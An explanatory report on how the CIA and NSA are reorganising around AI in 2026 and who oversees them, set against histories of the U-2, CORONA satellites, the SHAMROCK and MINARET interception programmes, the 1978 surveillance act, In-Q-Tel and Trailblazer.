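# How intelligence agencies are reorganising around AI, and who oversees them

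## Intelligence agencies, their overseers and what AI changes

In 2026 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and National Security Agency (NSA) both reorganised, partly around artificial intelligence (AI). The CIA rebuilt the division that runs its computer systems, and the NSA's director gave staff a plan for five new units, one of them devoted to AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA a part in testing commercial AI models before their release. On 5 June he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's rules for AI in national security.

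The agencies do most of their work in secret, so outsiders have few ways to tell whether a reorganisation improved anything. They depend on a small number of people with the clearance and authority to check.

### From a question to a report

An intelligence agency gathers information about foreign countries and threats and turns it into written judgments for officials who make decisions. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle*, a short public briefing, divides the work into five steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination (delivery). *How the IC Works*, the intelligence community's public guide, adds a sixth step, evaluation, which takes place during all the others.

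The CIA's example is a satellite photograph in which analysts count the aircraft at a foreign military base. Suppose a defence official wants to know whether a hostile state is about to move bombers towards its border. At the collection step, a satellite photographs the base and another agency intercepts its radio traffic. At the processing step, an imagery specialist counts fourteen aircraft, up from six the week before, and a linguist translates the radio messages. An analyst then compares the count with the translations and older reports, judges that an exercise is more likely than a deployment, and states how confident she is. The report goes to the official, who may well ask another question. In practice the steps overlap, and officials sometimes take the photograph without waiting for the analysis.

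Agencies use AI at several stages of intelligence work, though officials have described some more fully than others. On collection, The Decoder reported in *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* that the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA's hacking arm, will make greater use of AI. Processing involves the largest volume of material. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, in areas such as data processing and translation. In the example, a model could count the aircraft in every photograph of every base, and the specialist would look only at those where the number had changed. That would save a great deal of labour, but an analyst who never opens a photograph would not catch a miscount in it.

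The CIA has been most forthcoming about its use of AI in analysis. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that will be built into analysts' software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), they will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sourcing and argument. Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That promise is hard to keep, because when the software drafts a key judgment, it selects the explanation from which the analyst starts. Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report produced with no human involvement. His disclosure establishes that the CIA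 tried this, but not that the report was good.

The delivery of intelligence to policymakers has drawn less comment. In a June speech listing the CIA's technology changes, director John Ratcliffe gave no example of AI used at this step (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). A policymaker may still receive text that a model helped to write, and is probably the reader least able to tell which sentences came from the model.

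### The agencies and their units

Eighteen organisations make up the American intelligence community, and most belong to a larger department or a branch of the armed forces. The CIA is an independent agency that collects and analyses foreign intelligence. When the president directs, it also carries out covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government conceals its role. The CIA describes itself as a source of information for policymakers. It does not make policy and is not a law enforcement body.

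The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Its director, Army General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. The NSA says its two missions are signals intelligence, which is drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and cybersecurity, above all for national security systems. These are the government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and related cryptography. Because the NSA both breaks into networks and defends them, it is well placed to judge how good an AI model is at hacking, which is probably why the president gave it that task.

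The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates all eighteen intelligence agencies. Jay Clayton, its director since 3 August 2026, heads the community, advises the president and oversees the National Intelligence Program, the budget for intelligence work that serves the government as a whole. ODNI's *Leadership* also lists a chief AI officer for the community, Allison Curran, who chairs a council of chief AI officers. Clayton has limited power over any single agency. According to the CIA's *Organization*, the CIA's own director controls its operations, personnel and budget, and Ratcliffe and Rudd themselves redrew the structures of their two agencies.

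The CIA has two overlapping kinds of unit, directorates and mission centres. A directorate is a large permanent division built around a function, such as analysis or technology. A mission centre brings together staff from several functions to work on one subject or target, such as China. *Ask Molly* (2024), a CIA column for people curious about working there, compares directorates with the branches of the armed forces and mission centres with the combatant commands, which direct military operations in a region or field. Directorates hire staff, train them and manage their careers, and mission centres put them to work. An expert on Chinese missiles might belong to the Directorate of Analysis for a whole career and spend several years of it working in the China Mission Center.

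The label brings advantages. When Ratcliffe promoted the Center for Cyber Intelligence out of a directorate in October 2025, its leaders began reporting directly to him and the centre gained priority for staff and resources, as The Record reported in *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division*. A former Trump administration official told the outlet that the change would make the centre "more of a player at the table".

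The CIA now has five directorates and eleven mission centres, none of them for AI. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA will replace its directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. These may work differently from the CIA's mission centres, which borrow people whom the directorates have recruited and trained. At an NSA without directorates, someone else would have to recruit and train staff.

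### Who can check an agency

An intelligence agency's closest overseers work inside it. A general counsel advises the director on what the law allows; the CIA (2026) announced the Senate's confirmation of its current general counsel, Joshua Simmons, in January. An inspector general audits and investigates the agency's programmes and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Reporting to Congress gives the office some independence that the lawyers lack. *How the IC Works* mistakenly lists inspectors general under the judicial branch, but they work within executive agencies.

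Each chamber of Congress has an intelligence committee. These committees help set the agencies' budgets and can write limits on the agencies' activities into law. The executive must notify the House committee of plans for covert action. Other committees, including those for the armed services, the judiciary and appropriations, share some of this work.

The main court is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978. The chief justice appoints eleven federal judges to it for terms of up to seven years. They rule on government requests for surveillance, usually after hearing only the government's side.

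Independent boards are the fourth kind of check. The most important is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which by law has five members and can review policies and programmes and advise on new ones. Its review power covers efforts to protect the country from terrorism, wording that would exclude an AI tool that helps analysts follow Chinese shipbuilding.

Most of these checks developed around particular steps of the intelligence process. The court deals with collection and the rules for handling what an agency has collected, and the committees follow money and operations. No overseer on the official list is specifically responsible for AI, so an inspector general or committee has to decide on its own to check whether a model translated an intercept correctly or led an analyst towards the wrong judgment.

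### Why frontier models are different

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the narrower term "covered frontier model" for one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA director decides which models qualify.

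Private firms build frontier models for general use. Private contractors also built reconnaissance satellites, but the government commissioned them, set their specifications and was the only customer. An agency that adopts a commercial model is using a product designed mainly for other customers, and the company may keep the power to update it, restrict it or switch it off. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) reflects this concern. In it, President Trump told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which they depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

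The models also change every few months. Ratcliffe said that before he took office, the CIA needed as long as 24 months to acquire a new technology for the whole agency, then at least nine more for a security assessment, and that the process often took three years or more. If developers replace their best model every six months, a model acquired through a three-year process is six generations old when it arrives. Even Ratcliffe's new goal, to complete most acquisitions within six months, would leave officers about one generation behind the public. Faster buying also carries a risk, because a delay in the security assessment can mean that somebody has found a fault.

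It is also difficult to predict what a model will do. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well on its training tasks, instead of writing rules for its behaviour. Nobody can tell from those numbers how it will respond to every new input. Inspecting a model as one would an aircraft or a conventional program therefore reveals little about how it will behave, so agencies have to test it, limit what it can access and monitor it in use.

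The official texts reflect this. NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed, which requires supervising the system but not predicting its behaviour. Trump gave the NSA director and the heads of ODNI and the Department of War 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The June executive order likewise calls for a classified benchmarking process to test what models can do in cyber operations.

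Each of these features makes the others harder to manage. Test results describe one version of a model, and the supplier may release a new one before an inspector general has finished reading the results. To repeat the tests, an overseer needs technical staff, access to the model and perhaps the supplier's cooperation. An agency's own files may not provide any of these.

### What a reorganisation can change

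An agency that reorganises around a technology can change its structure, purchasing, staff, rules and relations with suppliers. Changes to structure are the easiest to announce. Rudd's announcement started a 30-day period for the NSA's changes, and a former official told Matishak to expect the new centres to be in full operation by January. Ratcliffe denied that the CIA's changes amount to "redrawn lines on an org chart". A new structure can leave the work itself unchanged, a risk that Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA from 2018 to 2024, had in mind when he spoke about the plan in October. He supported the change but said that its effect would depend on "how you implement the change", as Otto (2026) reported in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*. Nakasone sits on the board of OpenAI, a leading developer of frontier models, so he is not a neutral judge of a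 reorganisation that favours AI.

Acquisition covers how an agency chooses, buys, security-checks and installs technology. The CIA has centralised vendor vetting and shortened the approval process for new software and equipment. Changes like these produce figures, such as months per purchase, that outsiders can at least compare over time, but the figures measure speed and don't show whether the intelligence improved.

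Staffing may be the slowest thing to change, and an agency can open an AI centre on schedule but still lack people who understand the models. According to figures Nakasone cited, the average age in the government's national security workforce is 47, with half of the workforce over 50, a tenth under 30 and 13.5% able to retire immediately. The NSA began its reorganisation after a year in which thousands of career employees left under pressure from the administration to shrink the workforce, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts*.

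Rules determine what an agency may do with a tool, who must approve it and what records exist afterwards. They are often public, so they are the easiest part for an outsider to examine, although NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex.

Once an agency depends on a supplier's model, their relations concern who controls it, including whether the company may refuse certain uses and how the government can respond. NSPM-11 directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year where national security requires them. These exceptions reflect the limit of the threat, since an agency can punish a supplier only to the extent that it can manage without the supplier's model.

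## Spy planes, satellites and mass interception, 1945–1978

American intelligence agencies depended on private companies for new technology long before AI. In the 1950s Lockheed built the aircraft that photographed Soviet airfields. The aircraft, and the satellites that followed, produced some of the best intelligence of the Cold War, but also led to a long quarrel over who should run them. Since 1945, three telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of messages they carried, so the NSA could read Americans' private messages. Congress did not pass a law to control such surveillance until 1978.

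### A plane the Air Force had rejected

In 1954 the United States had no reliable way to count Soviet bombers. President Eisenhower, who feared a surprise attack, asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assemble a panel of scientists. Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, led its small group on intelligence. The group took up a Lockheed design that the Air Force had rejected, essentially a glider with a jet engine that could fly above 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. According to the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, walked out of a briefing on a high-altitude spy plane in April 1954, complaining that it wasted his time.

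The CIA was reluctant too. Its director, Allen Dulles, thought the agency should keep to human agents and secret communications, according to the CIA's classified history of the aircraft, which became the U-2 (CIA, 1992). Land and Killian took the project directly to Eisenhower, who approved it in November 1954 on condition that it stay clear of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalries between the armed services.

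Dulles gave the job to his special assistant, Richard Bissell. When Bissell asked who would pay for it, Dulles replied that nobody had mentioned that. Bissell found the money in a reserve fund for covert action, which the director could spend without the vouchers required of other officials. The project had its own staff for contracts, finance, security and communications, so Bissell did not need the CIA's directorates for these. Land's group had estimated that the system would take 20 months and cost $22 million.

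Lockheed got unusual freedom as well. The Air Force normally gave contractors detailed technical specifications, and its rules required airframes strong enough for sharp turns at high speed. The extra weight would have stopped the plane from flying high enough to be safe. The CIA told Lockheed how the aircraft had to perform and left the design to Kelly Johnson, its chief designer on the project. Johnson seated his engineers within 50 feet of the assembly line so they could fix most design faults in hours. He started work without a contract, and in February 1955 Bissell posted a cheque to Johnson's home to keep the work going. The first U-2 flew that August, about eight months after Eisenhower's approval, and Lockheed delivered the fleet on time and under budget.

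The president's backing mattered again when the Air Force tried to take over the project. Its chief of staff, Nathan Twining, wanted LeMay's command to run the missions once the planes were ready, and he and Dulles argued for months. Eisenhower decided in the CIA's favour, writing that flights over Russia by uniformed American servicemen would legally be an act of war. The Air Force still chose and trained the pilots, planned the routes and provided about half of the government staff, and Bissell later described its share of the project as "49 percent of the common stock".

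Haines's *National Reconnaissance Office*, an official history of the body that later ran American spy satellites, counts 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union between June 1956 and May 1960. On 5 July 1956 one of them photographed an airfield with fewer than three dozen of the new Soviet heavy bombers. The Air Force was claiming at the time that the Soviets had deployed nearly a hundred, but later flights found no more at other major airfields. This is unusually good evidence that a reorganisation worked, because it changed the estimate of how many bombers the Soviets had. It also helped that the count came from an agency that, unlike the Air Force, had no bombers of its own to justify.

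Outside checks on the programme were weak. Eisenhower created a board of consultants in January 1956 to oversee the intelligence agencies, but its first chairman was Killian, who had helped persuade him to build the U-2. Spending without vouchers sped up the project but also put it beyond ordinary auditing. Secrecy rules often kept the photographs even from the CIA's own analysts. The public learned of the flights after 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers.

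### Satellites and the fight to control them

In April 1956 the Air Force proposed its own reconnaissance project, a satellite system that would be fully operational by late 1963 at a cost of nearly $115 million. The first satellites would develop film in orbit and transmit the pictures to the ground. The estimate soon rose to $600 million, and the work made little progress until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Killian and Land then urged Eisenhower to start with a simpler satellite that would drop its exposed film back to earth in a capsule.

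Eisenhower gave this project, CORONA, to Bissell and the Air Force officer Osmond Ritland, who had managed the U-2. The CIA bought the cameras and capsules, and the Air Force supplied the rockets and spacecraft. Bissell recalled that the programme began "in a marvelously informal manner". He and Ritland divided the work as they went along and met all the suppliers once a month to hear about problems, especially with fitting one company's equipment to another's.

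CORONA needed that tolerance for trial and error, because more than a dozen attempts failed before the first film came back in August 1960. That one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By 1964 CORONA pictures showed individual missile sites, including a complex north of Mongolia and an anti-aircraft installation near Tallinn. Officials intended the programme to fill a gap until the Air Force's larger system was ready, but it was still launching satellites 14 years after it began.

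The informal arrangement depended on the people who had made it. In mid-1961 an Air Force colonel cancelled the launch of a new CORONA camera after the president's science adviser expressed doubts about it. Bissell's staff thought the Air Force had no authority to do this. Bissell appealed to his friend Joseph Charyk, the under secretary of the Air Force, who had the launch reinstated. Killian and Land concluded that the programme needed clearer lines of responsibility.

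A draft agreement of July 1961, published by the National Security Archive, would have put Bissell in charge of a new office with Charyk as his deputy. The version that the CIA and the Defense Department signed on 6 September instead gave the new National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) joint directors. According to the NRO, the agreement brought together many of the country's space and aerial reconnaissance projects. The government did not admit that the office existed until 1992. The National Security Archive treats its creation as part of a wider effort to hide a satellite programme that the government had once acknowledged openly.

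Within months the cooperation had broken down. Dulles, his deputy and Bissell had all left by February 1962, following the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Their successors did not share their friendship with Charyk, who complained that getting information from the CIA was "like pulling teeth". The two sides rewrote the agreement three times. The May 1962 version made Charyk sole director, and the March 1963 version set out the duties of a deputy, who was expected to be a CIA officer. The August 1965 version gave decisions to a committee made up of the director of central intelligence, the deputy secretary of defense and the president's science adviser.

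The Air Force and the CIA fought over the satellites partly out of pride, but also because they needed them for different purposes. The Air Force wanted them to serve military operations, and the CIA wanted answers to long-range questions about Soviet power. Whoever controlled the satellites would decide which places to photograph and how often. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, often sided with the CIA against the Air Force, even though the Air Force was part of his own department. He needed an independent view when he decided which weapons to buy, and sole control of the pictures would have given the Air Force an enormous advantage in arguing for the weapons it wanted.

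The struggle also changed the CIA's structure. Its new director, John McCone, set up a Directorate for Research in 1962 to bring the agency's technical work together. In August 1963 it gained the offices for scientific intelligence and computing and became the Directorate of Science and Technology, under the physicist Albert Wheelon. The CIA's history staff called the directorate "the most obvious legacy" of the spy-plane years in the foreword to *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* by Pedlow and Welzenbach (1998). Wheelon built satellites in open competition with the Air Force and clashed personally with Charyk's successor at the NRO, Brockway McMillan.

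Haines thought these quarrels crippled the NRO's decision-making in 1964, but that the rivalry also pushed both sides to develop better technology. He cited estimates that the NRO supplied nearly 90 percent of all intelligence data on the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The bomber count is firmer evidence of success, because Haines was the NRO's own historian and did not explain how the estimates were made.

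### Telegrams on tape

President Truman created the NSA in 1952 by a secret directive, and no law defined what it could do. The agency inherited SHAMROCK, its largest programme for intercepting Americans' messages, which the Army had begun in August 1945. The fullest public account is the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, which came out of a Senate investigation led by Frank Church of Idaho.

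Military censors had screened all international telegrams during the Second World War, and the Army wanted to keep receiving foreign governments' messages in peacetime. It sent two representatives to the telegraph companies in New York. ITT refused outright. Western Union agreed to take part unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal, so the two men went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT gave in and RCA also joined, although the companies' lawyers had all advised against it.

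The executives wanted protection from prosecution. In 1947 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, assured ITT and RCA that they had it, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June his office asked Congress to relax the law on disclosing telegrams. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in a closed meeting, though not unanimously. Forrestal's representative said the department did not want a Senate floor debate so late in the session. The bill went no further, and SHAMROCK continued without it.

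RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union provided only certain foreign messages. In the early years the telegrams arrived on paper tape and microfilm, and staff sorted them by hand. They could quickly pick out foreign targets' messages because the headings carried special codes. To find every telegram that mentioned a particular American, someone would have had to read the full text of each one. That was impractical because of the quantity, which a former NSA official remembered as "miles and miles and miles of punched tape".

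RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in 1963. A computer could check a tape against a list of words, and adding another name to the list took almost no extra work. By 1964 the NSA was sorting RCA's traffic electronically, and ITT's tapes followed in about 1965. The Church Committee (1975) explained in a public session that a telegram to, from or mentioning an American on the NSA's list would now have gone to an analyst. The companies' customers had been protected mainly by the labour of reading their messages, and the switch to tape removed that protection without a new agreement by the companies or a new law from Congress.

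At first, the NSA carried the tapes from New York to its headquarters in Maryland and back on the same day. In 1966 the CIA rented an office in Manhattan for copying the tapes, under the guise of a television tape processing company. The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in SHAMROCK's last two or three years. The companies apparently never asked whether the NSA was reading Americans' messages, and the NSA never told them.

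### The watch list

The names came mostly from other agencies. From time to time in the early 1960s, the FBI gave the NSA the names of Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and the Secret Service asked it to look for threats to the president. In October 1967, after large protests over civil rights and the Vietnam War, the Army asked the NSA to find out whether foreign governments were influencing the protesters. A senior NSA official called the request "unprecedented". Other agencies then began sending names of Americans in large numbers, and the NSA searched for them in the international telephone calls and telegrams it was already collecting.

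About 1,200 American names appeared on this list between 1967 and 1973. The FBI submitted about 950 of them, the Secret Service about 180 and the CIA about 30. At their peak in early 1973, the watch lists held 600 American names and 6,000 foreign ones. The NSA produced about 2,000 reports from the American names between 1969 and 1973, and had destroyed the earlier material. A separate list of 450 Americans suspected of drug trafficking led to about 1,900 more reports. For that list, the NSA went beyond its existing collection and monitored telephone circuits between the United States and South America.

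In July 1969 NSA officials codenamed the main project MINARET and gave it a charter that restricted knowledge of it. Staff left serial numbers and any mention of the NSA off the reports. The Church Committee noted that most of the intercepted messages were personal and innocuous. Analysts also saw messages that only mentioned someone on the list, so the searches spread well beyond the people named and picked up one message about a senator's wife and another about a peace concert.

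The NSA (1975) described the watch list as a response to "external requirements", meaning other agencies had asked for it. The board that normally approved such requests never approved this one. An FBI official testified that his bureau got very little of value from it, and the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, said monitoring had prevented a major terrorist act and stopped some large drug shipments. Neither example concerned foreign influence over protest, which was the Army's reason for asking.

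Court cases led officials to end the watch list, though no court ever ruled on it. In 1972 the Supreme Court decided that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on national security grounds, but it did not decide whether this applied to foreign powers and their agents. The next year prosecutors dropped a criminal case rather than reveal that the NSA had intercepted the defendants' messages. Allen, the NSA's new director, suspended the reports, and the attorney general told the agency that the practice was of doubtful legality. Officials had chosen to end the list of Americans by the end of 1973, but the Church Committee warned that without a law the NSA could start again whenever the executive ordered it.

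### The Church Committee and the new court

The Senate set up the Church Committee in January 1975, after press reports that the CIA had spied on Americans. Snider recalled in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the committee assigned him and one colleague to investigate the NSA. Their lead came from an earlier commission's papers, which mentioned that the CIA had provided cover for copying telegrams in New York. They asked the NSA about it in June and got no confirmation. In July the agency offered to brief only the committee's two most senior members. It gave a detailed answer in September, after newspapers had printed parts of the story.

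The committee still lacked some documents when Church read the findings into the public record. Four months later, in March 1976, the Defense Department reported that an NSA employee had come forward with another file on SHAMROCK. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives as the final report was being printed. They revealed the 1948 attempt to change the law, which the committee had told the public never reached Congress.

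Senators disagreed about whether to make SHAMROCK public. John Tower, the committee's vice-chairman, thought the programme was wrong but argued that disclosure would help the Soviet Union and serve no useful purpose. Barry Goldwater added that the committee already knew enough to recommend a law. Walter Huddleston replied that Congress could not legislate "in a vacuum" and that the public needed some knowledge of the problem first. The history of the 1948 bill supports Huddleston. Officials tried to settle the matter in private then, and the programme ran for another 27 years without a law.

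The Church Committee, which was temporary, recommended a permanent successor. The Senate created its intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. Until then, a few senior members of other committees had overseen intelligence alongside their main work. The new committees had their own staff with security clearances and could review the same programme year after year.

President Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act on 25 October 1978. In 1972 the Supreme Court had left open whether the government needed a warrant to wiretap foreign powers and their agents. Under the act, an agency that wanted to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence generally had to apply to a judge of a new court, with the attorney general's approval. The judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or someone acting for one, and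 could not base that finding solely on an American's lawful protest. The agency also had to follow approved limits on keeping and sharing information about Americans, and most orders expired after 90 days unless a judge renewed them.

The court began with seven judges and now has eleven. The judges met in secret and heard only the government's side because a suspect who knew about a wiretap would stop talking. If the court refused an application, the government could appeal to a separate panel of three judges. Under these rules, the FBI could not have had the NSA target a protester in the United States just by sending a name. It would have needed evidence that this particular person was working for a foreign power.

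Much of the NSA's work fell outside the Act, which applied mainly to surveillance inside the United States or aimed at a particular American there. When the NSA targeted foreigners abroad and happened to collect an American's message, executive rules still governed what it could do. The Church Committee had wanted a legislative charter covering all of the agency's signals intelligence, but Congress never passed one.

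| Practice | Began | Ended | Years from start to the 1978 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | May 1975 | 33 |
| Electronic sorting of SHAMROCK telegrams | By 1964 | May 1975 | 14 |
| Systematic watch list of Americans | October 1967 | Autumn 1973 | 11 |
| Drug watch list | June 1970 | June 1973 | 8 |

All of these practices had stopped before Carter signed the Act. Congress passed it just under three years after Church publicly described SHAMROCK in November 1975, so about nine-tenths of the 33-year delay came before the public knew. Secrecy does not fully explain the delay, because the chairmen of both judiciary committees had heard about the government's arrangement with the telegraph companies in June 1948. Neither committee had a continuing duty to follow it up.

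## The internet and digital data, 1999–2016

In the 1950s the government could order a spy plane and be its only customer, but by the late 1990s companies were building the most useful new computing for the general public, and the CIA and the NSA were falling behind. The NSA, which had long intercepted radio and telephone signals, also had to follow its targets onto the internet. Between 1999 and 2016 the two agencies made four large attempts to catch up. The CIA founded an investment firm and later a digital directorate, while the NSA ran a huge software programme and then merged its two main divisions. During this period the NSA also collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, until Congress ended the practice in 2015.

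### An investment firm for the CIA

In 1998 the CIA had little contact with Silicon Valley start-ups. Few of them wanted its business, partly because small companies often found federal purchasing rules too costly to follow. The CIA decided to pay an outside firm to deal with the start-ups. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, set up the firm as an independent nonprofit in February 1999. It soon took the name In-Q-Tel, after the gadget-maker Q in the James Bond films.

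According to Yannuzzi's *In-Q-Tel*, the CIA's own early account of the firm, the agency gave In-Q-Tel a list of problems, such as how to browse the internet without leaving traces, and a five-year agreement outside the normal purchasing rules. In-Q-Tel could then fund a company or form a joint venture without CIA approval. At first it worked only on unclassified technology, and mainly where there was also a commercial market. The companies could keep ownership of their inventions, and the government got the right to use them. The CIA had earlier given Lockheed similar freedom in developing the U-2 spy plane.

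In-Q-Tel's first-year budget was about $28 million. By 2025 it had helped launch more than 800 companies. German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, estimated from In-Q-Tel's tax filings that it had invested at least $1.8 billion. The firm was originally meant to support itself over time and rely less on CIA money. It still receives around $100 million a year from taxpayers, although it holds roughly $1 billion in assets.

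In-Q-Tel's best-known success is Keyhole, a mapping company it backed in 2003. Within weeks, according to In-Q-Tel, the Pentagon's mapping agency was using Keyhole's software to support troops in Iraq. Google later bought the company and turned its product into Google Earth. In-Q-Tel also invested early in Palantir, which supplies data analysis software to the military and the intelligence agencies.

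But commercial success was not the CIA's main aim. Yannuzzi wrote that the venture would be a failure if CIA managers did not use its products, and he expected getting them to do so to be the hardest part. An independent panel reviewed the firm in 2001 and published its findings as *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence*. Several members began as sceptics, but the panel came to support the model and urged the CIA to get better at adopting the products.

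Other outside evidence is thin. In 2004 a researcher at the Air Force Institute of Technology interviewed the heads of a dozen companies In-Q-Tel had funded. The interviews suggested that In-Q-Tel had reached businesses that were not looking for government work, but they included no companies that had not taken its money. Press critics have pointed out that some of its board members had ties to companies it backed. Government contracting officers would normally look for such conflicts, but the CIA's agreement with In-Q-Tel kept those officers out of its deals.

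### Trailblazer and ThinThread

The NSA's main difficulty was the volume of data. An analyst had to find one useful email among millions, many of which belonged to Americans. In 1996 a team under Ed Loomis, an NSA computer systems designer, began work on software that would sort internet traffic automatically. According to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017), its successor, ThinThread, would pick out the messages most likely to matter and mask data belonging to Americans.

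General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, preferred a much larger programme called Trailblazer and signed its charter in March 2000. It was meant to handle telephone calls as well as internet traffic, and to be built largely from commercial technology. The NSA planned a first working version for the 2009 financial year, so its engineers had to design for the internet as it would be nine years later.

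Hayden rejected ThinThread in August 2001, Type Investigations (2013) reported. He later said it was no answer to the "volume, variety and velocity of modern communications". His lawyers also worried that it would collect too much data from Americans, even if it masked that data afterwards. ThinThread's supporters suspected another motive, because some of Hayden's senior officials had come from SAIC, a contractor that won work on Trailblazer.

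The House intelligence committee ordered an outside study of the NSA's modernisation. In July 2001 the study reported that Trailblazer was "poorly executed" and criticised its expense. In 2002 Loomis, two NSA colleagues and Diane Roark, who worked for the committee, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA employee, joined them.

Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* quoted the main findings of the audit, which was finished in December 2004. The auditors found that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available. They also said the agency might be developing "a less capable long-term digital network exploitation solution" that would take longer and cost significantly more. The full audit, Department of Defense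 Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), includes the NSA's reply, in which managers rejected two of the recommendations and said the world's most advanced code experts were confident in what the agency had done. Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked to stay anonymous because they feared reprisals from management.

ThinThread had problems too. In March 2002 a test team found that development with its pilot site was going smoothly, but that its developers had written no user manual, no programme plan and no clear set of goals, so nobody could have determined whether it had succeeded. The testers called the lack of documentation a serious risk, though they thought a properly staffed team could overcome it. These faults are common in prototypes built by a few people. ThinThread was not ready for the whole agency to use in 2002, but this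 doesn't show that Hayden chose the better system.

The NSA cancelled Trailblazer in 2006 and has never published its cost. Pat Eddington, a former CIA analyst and one of the programme's critics, put it at close to $1 billion. The public could not read the audit until June 2011, when the Project On Government Oversight obtained a heavily redacted copy. By then the FBI had raided the complainants' homes, and prosecutors had charged Drake under the Espionage Act. Their case failed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

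Trailblazer is the only one of the four attempts with a detailed independent audit that outsiders can read. However, the audit came nearly five years after the charter, and the programme continued for at least another year. Most of the technical comparison is also redacted, so outsiders still can't tell which system would have worked better.

### The 2004 law and a theory of failure

On 17 December 2004, President George W. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, Congress's main response to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In one of those failures, the CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, held a US visa, but nobody put him on a watch list until August 2001. He became one of the hijackers.

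The commission that investigated the attacks thought part of the trouble was that nobody was really in charge of the intelligence community. The CIA's director also led the community in name, but the secretary of defense controlled about four-fifths of the money. The 2004 law separated the two jobs and created the director of national intelligence, with ODNI as a staff. The new director would prepare the main intelligence budget, set priorities for all the agencies and make them share information.

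The Defense Department's allies in Congress feared that the military would lose control of the NSA and the satellites, and they won a clause protecting the existing authority of department heads. That clause is one reason the director still has limited power over any single agency. The same law created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which later reviewed the phone records programme.

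In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that the intelligence system itself had left the country vulnerable to the attacks, though many other accounts blamed individual mistakes. She studied the record of the CIA and the FBI from 1991 to 2001 and judged the agencies by whether they changed as fast as the threats they faced. She also traced more than 300 proposals for intelligence reform, most of which had led to nothing.

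At a Wilson Center event, she described three causes of failure. Large bureaucracies tend to resist change. Officials also follow their own interests, and agencies have little reason to share information with their rivals. The American system divides power between the president and Congress, so a reform can fail at many points. An agency that can't adapt usually keeps its budget, whereas a company may go out of business.

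The compromise over the 2004 law fits the third cause well. In-Q-Tel's history also gives the theory some support. Michael Crow, who helped start the firm and chairs its board, told German that "administrative-type people" in government had wanted to kill it. The CIA got past them by creating a separate organisation with its own rules.

Trailblazer is harder to explain in this way. Hayden committed the NSA to a radical change instead of clinging to old methods, and the agency then managed it badly, as private companies often do with large software projects. Self-interest doesn't explain the original plan, though it may explain why so many witnesses were afraid to speak and why managers defended the programme for so long.

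### A digital directorate at the CIA

John Brennan, the CIA's director, announced a reorganisation of the agency in March 2015. That October it opened the Directorate of Digital Innovation, its first new directorate since Science and Technology in 1963. Brennan thought digital technology now affected everything the agency did. An officer travelling under a false name, for example, left traces in border databases, phone records and other people's photographs.

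The new directorate brought together the CIA's hackers, the staff who ran its computer systems and the unit that collected public information such as foreign broadcasts and social media. Brennan created ten mission centres at the same time, and the directorate was supposed to supply all of them with digital skills. The CIA did not publish what this cost or how it would judge the results.

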